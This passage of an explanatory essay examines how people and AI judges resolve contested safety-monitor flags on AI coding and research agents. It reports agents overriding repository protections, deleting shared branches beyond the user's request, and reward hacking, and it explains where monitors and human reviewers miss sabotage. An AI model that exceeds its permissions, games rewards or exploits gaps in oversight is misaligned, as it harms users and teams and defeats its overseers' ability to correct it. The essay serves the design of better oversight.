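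The pipeline can ask for the user's approval without relying on the agent's wording, by showing the user the exact command and storing the answer with it. Codex's override for denied actions works roughly this way: OpenAI's software, not the agent, reports to the reviewer what the user approved. The software should also explain the danger, since a user may recognise a command without realising that it affects the whole team.

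Some users may consent without saying so. In another session from Zhang's study, an agent repeatedly merged changes by overriding the repository's protections, and the user responded by asking it to commit more changes. The user may have found the shortcut convenient, or may not have noticed it. A rule that requires named consent will treat the override as unauthorised in both cases, which will sometimes go against what the user wanted. If the user is available, one specific question can settle this and is more useful than any argument the agent could make about what the user probably meant.

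## Who can decide a contested flag reliably?

When an agent and a monitor disagree, many pipelines send the case to a person. Studies from 2026 give little reason to assume that people decide such cases well, although most of these studies did not test how people review disputed flags.

### People approving commands

In the coding study where auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, Anthropic also measured how often people stopped them. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

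Adding a human reviewer alongside the classifier would have helped very little. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because their own code wasn't at risk. The experiment also counted only missed dangers, so someone who rejected every prompt would have scored perfectly.

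More importantly, it measured routine approval. A tester saw the dangerous command unmarked among dozens of ordinary ones, whereas someone who examines a contested flag knows that a monitor flagged the action and why somebody disagrees. People may well pay more attention when they know this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Plans may need changing more often, though, and approving 97% of prompts isn't necessarily careless if nearly all the commands are safe. But if a company sends its reviewers dozens of flags a day and most are wrong, examining flags could become routine approval too.

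### Auditors with 90 minutes per case

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave people much more time and information. A human researcher, standing in for a misaligned AI, produced 10 honest transcripts of AI safety research and 12 in which the researcher deliberately steered the project to a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience in machine learning and AI safety carried out 104 audits.

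Auditors had 90 minutes of active work for each audit. They could read the report, code and logged commands, consult AI assistants, and run experiments with no limit on computing costs. They knew that each transcript had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and at the end they estimated the probability that theirs was.

Shenoy and colleagues summarise the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged transcript gave a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The auditors scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing.

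| Probability at which an audit counts as an accusation | Audits of sabotaged transcripts that accused | Audits of honest transcripts that accused |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 54% | 51% | 31% |

If only 1% of transcripts were sabotaged and the rates at the 50% cut-off stayed the same, the base-rate formula used for monitors implies that about 1.6% of accusations would be right. Shenoy and colleagues offer this as an illustration, since auditors who expected less sabotage might judge differently.

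At the same cut-off, an accusation multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 1.6 and a clearance divides them by about 1.4. If reviewers judged flags this badly, a flag with a 17% chance of being right would have a 24% chance after a reviewer upheld it and 12% after a reviewer rejected it. In the earlier examples, holding the branch deletion was worthwhile if the flag had more than a 1.6% chance of being right, and recording misconduct required a 90% chance, so the review would change neither decision.

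Most disputes over flags should be easier to decide than the auditors' task, which was to distinguish deliberate sabotage from honest mistakes across a whole project. In the branch case, for example, a reviewer can look up which branches the command would delete. The auditors' results are more relevant to a finding of misconduct, which also requires judging why the agent acted.

Current AI models may be somewhat better than the human auditors at deciding contested flags, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.74 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73, although neither could run experiments.

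Using more than one auditor helped with the related task of identifying what the researcher had done wrong. Individual auditors averaged 22%, with half credit for partial answers. Taking the better answer from two auditors raised this to 34%, and pooling all three to six audits of each transcript raised it to 47%. The two higher figures assume that someone can tell which suggestion is correct.

### A second look with more evidence

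Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, tested how much a fuller record helps language-model reviewers. In an experiment that allowed agents to cheat, a panel of three models that read only the submitted code and the reported score missed 33 of 505 confirmed cases of reward hacking, or 6.5%.

A review of the full trajectory (the record of the agent's steps) then caught 21 of those 33 and cleared 12. Three of the 33 may have been legitimate work, and without them the full review cleared 9 of 30. Because this comparison covers only cheating that the first panel missed, it can't show whether a full review also raises more false alarms.

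New reviewers seem to help less when they get no additional evidence. In another part of the study, a panel of different models read the same limited material and again cleared 44 of the 56 cases that the original panel had wrongly cleared. It corrected about 21% of the mistakes, compared with 64% for the full-trajectory review. The two reviews covered different cases, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company that appeals a flag to a new reviewer should probably also give that reviewer new evidence.

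### Reviewers who adopt the AI's view

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. It matters for disputed flags because the reviewer usually starts with the monitor's verdict and may ask another AI system to explain the case.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) reports that the analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four analytical decisions, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. Each decision had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this.

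*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that the analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in the trial were defensible, so it doesn't show that analysts accept bad advice. But many contested flags also depend on a question with two defensible answers, such as whether "clean up old branches" included branches on the server. If an AI assistant favours one reading, the reviewer may adopt it and then sincerely describe the decision as independent. A reviewer's written justification is therefore weak evidence that they reached the conclusion alone.

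AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarises five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants. In one, people withheld judgement in 35% of answers without AI advice, but in 1% when the advice appeared automatically. The researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the effect might be smaller with a good monitor. Rewarding accuracy made people withhold judgement more often, but still much less often than people without AI advice. Flag reviewers need "can't tell" as an official answer, because otherwise they will record doubtful cases as confirmed violations or false alarms.

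A company could have reviewers read the command and the user's messages and write down a provisional view before they see the verdict or anyone's argument. This would reveal when they change their minds, but it may not prevent undue influence. In the trial, the agent's preference made analysts who had already taken a side 53 percentage points more likely to switch. Replacing the reviewers with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that even judges able to check the facts themselves reinterpret the same evidence when the wording hints at a preferred verdict.

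### Time, authority and independence

Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing, have real control over it and can step in early enough. They recommend that companies assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. Otherwise, the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they could not realistically have prevented.

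The time reviewers need is the easiest of these to underestimate. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors scored 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after an hour and 0.59 after 90 minutes, and that small improvement may be due to chance. OpenAI's investigators have 30 minutes to clear an urgent flag on an internal agent. They may know the system much better than the auditors knew the research, but some cases will still be unresolved after 30 minutes.

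Thorough review also takes too long to apply to every flag. In the earlier example, auto mode's full pipeline raised about 483 flags per 100,000 actions. At 30 minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take one person about six working weeks. Limiting thorough review to contested flags and a sample of the others would make it practical.

A reviewer with authority can release the flagged command, keep it blocked even when the user is impatient, and correct the record. Some current products don't give reviewers all of these powers. For instance, nobody can resume an API conversation that OpenAI's monitor has stopped.

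Independence is harder to arrange because the person who knows most about a dispute often has an interest in it. The user knows what they meant by "old branches" but also wants the task finished. They can settle the meaning, but a colleague who works on one of the branches should settle whether anyone still needs it. The engineer who built the monitor can explain why it raised the flag, but shouldn't be the only judge of whether the flag was right.

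Expertise seems to help too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals completed the same data-science assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the work but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often examined the agent's output closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation erodes the skills overseers need. Practice on cases with known answers could slow this decline and would show the company how often each reviewer is wrong.

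### What the record has to contain

Even a careful, independent reviewer can't establish something that left no trace. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for when an agent's records can support a legal finding. It applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record can answer such a question only if it has two features:

- a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the categories that the question uses, such as "protected data" or "external channel";
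- the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether one event authorised another or whether information passed between them.

Janssen applies the criterion to four questions that a bare log of actions, times and permissions can't answer:

| Question | What the log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The agent sent something | What kind of data it was, and whether the channel led outside |
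| Could a person have intervened? | The action ran | Who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
| Was the agent's authority valid when it acted? | The agent used a permission | Whether the permission covered this action and was still in force |

Janssen illustrates the information barrier with two agents in one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the desk. A reviewer who examined each action separately would find nothing wrong, however long they spent.

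In the branch case, a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had permission from a log entry showing only that it deleted old-login at 14:02. The record would also have to show that old-login was a branch on the shared server and link the command to the user's request and any later message that changed it. If the software keeps only a shortened transcript, a reviewer may be unable to make that link a week later.

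But labelling the events can decide the dispute in advance. Someone who records "clean up old branches" as the authorisation for this deletion has accepted the agent's reading, and someone who records an "unauthorised deletion" has accepted the monitor's. The record should therefore keep the user's exact words and the command, and state who or what assigned each label. Janssen acknowledges that a record may be incomplete or falsely labelled, and so presents the two features as necessary but not sufficient.

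Even as a necessary condition, the criterion is narrow. Almost by definition, a record that omits a fact the answer depends on can't supply the answer alone, but reviewers can combine a poor log with other evidence, for example by asking the user. Janssen also requires a record to yield the correct answer in every case within the question's scope, whereas courts and companies regularly rely on evidence that only makes a conclusion more likely. The criterion also excludes evaluative questions, probably including whether approving the deletion was reckless.

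The criterion is therefore more useful for deciding what to save than what evidence to accept. Janssen plans to test it by giving expert panels the same cases with a bare log, a log with relations, or a record with both relations and typing. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the one with the fullest record, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 report describes the method but has no results yet.

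### Checking actions that nobody flagged

A company that reviews only flags can discover false alarms but not misses. In the example with 100,000 actions, auto mode's full pipeline catches 83 of the 100 dangerous ones. Reviewing all 483 flags would not uncover the other 17, which ran without a flag.

The same gap affects published comparisons. When Anthropic regraded flagged sessions from May and June 2026, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures leave out harm that the safety pipeline missed, and they depend on how many harmless sessions it flagged in each mode. Similarly, Huang and colleagues note that their 6.5% miss rate excludes cheating that both the first panel and the confirming panel overlooked, so the true rate may be higher.

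A random check of unflagged actions can find such misses because it doesn't depend on the monitor's judgement. But misses are rare. With 17 among about 99,500 unflagged actions, a random check of 1,000 would usually find none. That result would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.3%, or roughly 300 dangerous actions, far more than the pipeline caught.

Checking risky types of action more often makes the search for misses much more efficient. Suppose 12 of the 17 misses are among 2,000 unflagged deletions on shared systems. A random check of 1,000 of those deletions would find about six. Since the company checked half of the deletions, it would double that count to estimate that there are 12 misses among them. The company should also check a smaller random sample of everything else, because it may be wrong about which actions are risky.

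Reviewers can raise false alarms too. If they wrongly judged 1% of legitimate deletions to be dangerous, the same check would produce about ten false discoveries alongside the six real ones. A second person should therefore confirm each apparent miss using facts independent of the first reviewer's judgment, such as whether the user had named the branch. It also helps to mix flagged and unflagged actions in one queue and hide the monitor's verdict, so that reviewers don't assume an unflagged action is safe.

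### Using reversals to recalibrate the monitor

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. Reversing one flag is real-time oversight, and using that reversal to correct the monitor is systemic oversight.

The reason for a reversal determines whether anything needs to change, so the log should include that reason along with the monitor's version and input. If the user gave permission after the flag, the monitor may have made no mistake. If the monitor never received an earlier message naming the branches, engineers should fix its input. If it applied a rule that doesn't suit the team, the rule's owner should decide whether to change it. Retraining makes most sense when the monitor had the right information and rule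 but still reached the wrong conclusion.

Adjusting a monitor only in response to reversed flags would make it more lenient, because every reversal turns a flag into a clearance. The company would keep removing false alarms without learning that the monitor had also started to miss dangerous actions more often. Random checks help correct this by finding dangerous actions that the monitor missed. Engineers have to weight the reversals and misses according to how often reviewers checked each type of action, or the more heavily reviewed type will have too much influence on the monitor.

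Some reversals will also be wrong. Suppose that 17 of 100 flags are right and reviewers are as inaccurate as Shenoy and colleagues' auditors were at the 50% cut-off. They would reverse about 54 wrong flags and 8 correct ones, so about one reversal in eight would train the monitor to ignore a real danger. To catch such mistakes, a second reviewer can re-examine a sample of the decisions without knowing the first verdict. Later events can also reveal them, such as a colleague asking a week later where their branch has gone.

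Before deploying the adjusted monitor, the company should test it on reviewed cases that were not used in the adjustment, including confirmed misses from the random checks. If the new version raises fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous actions, the company can weigh the benefit of the first change against the harm of the second before deciding whether to use it.
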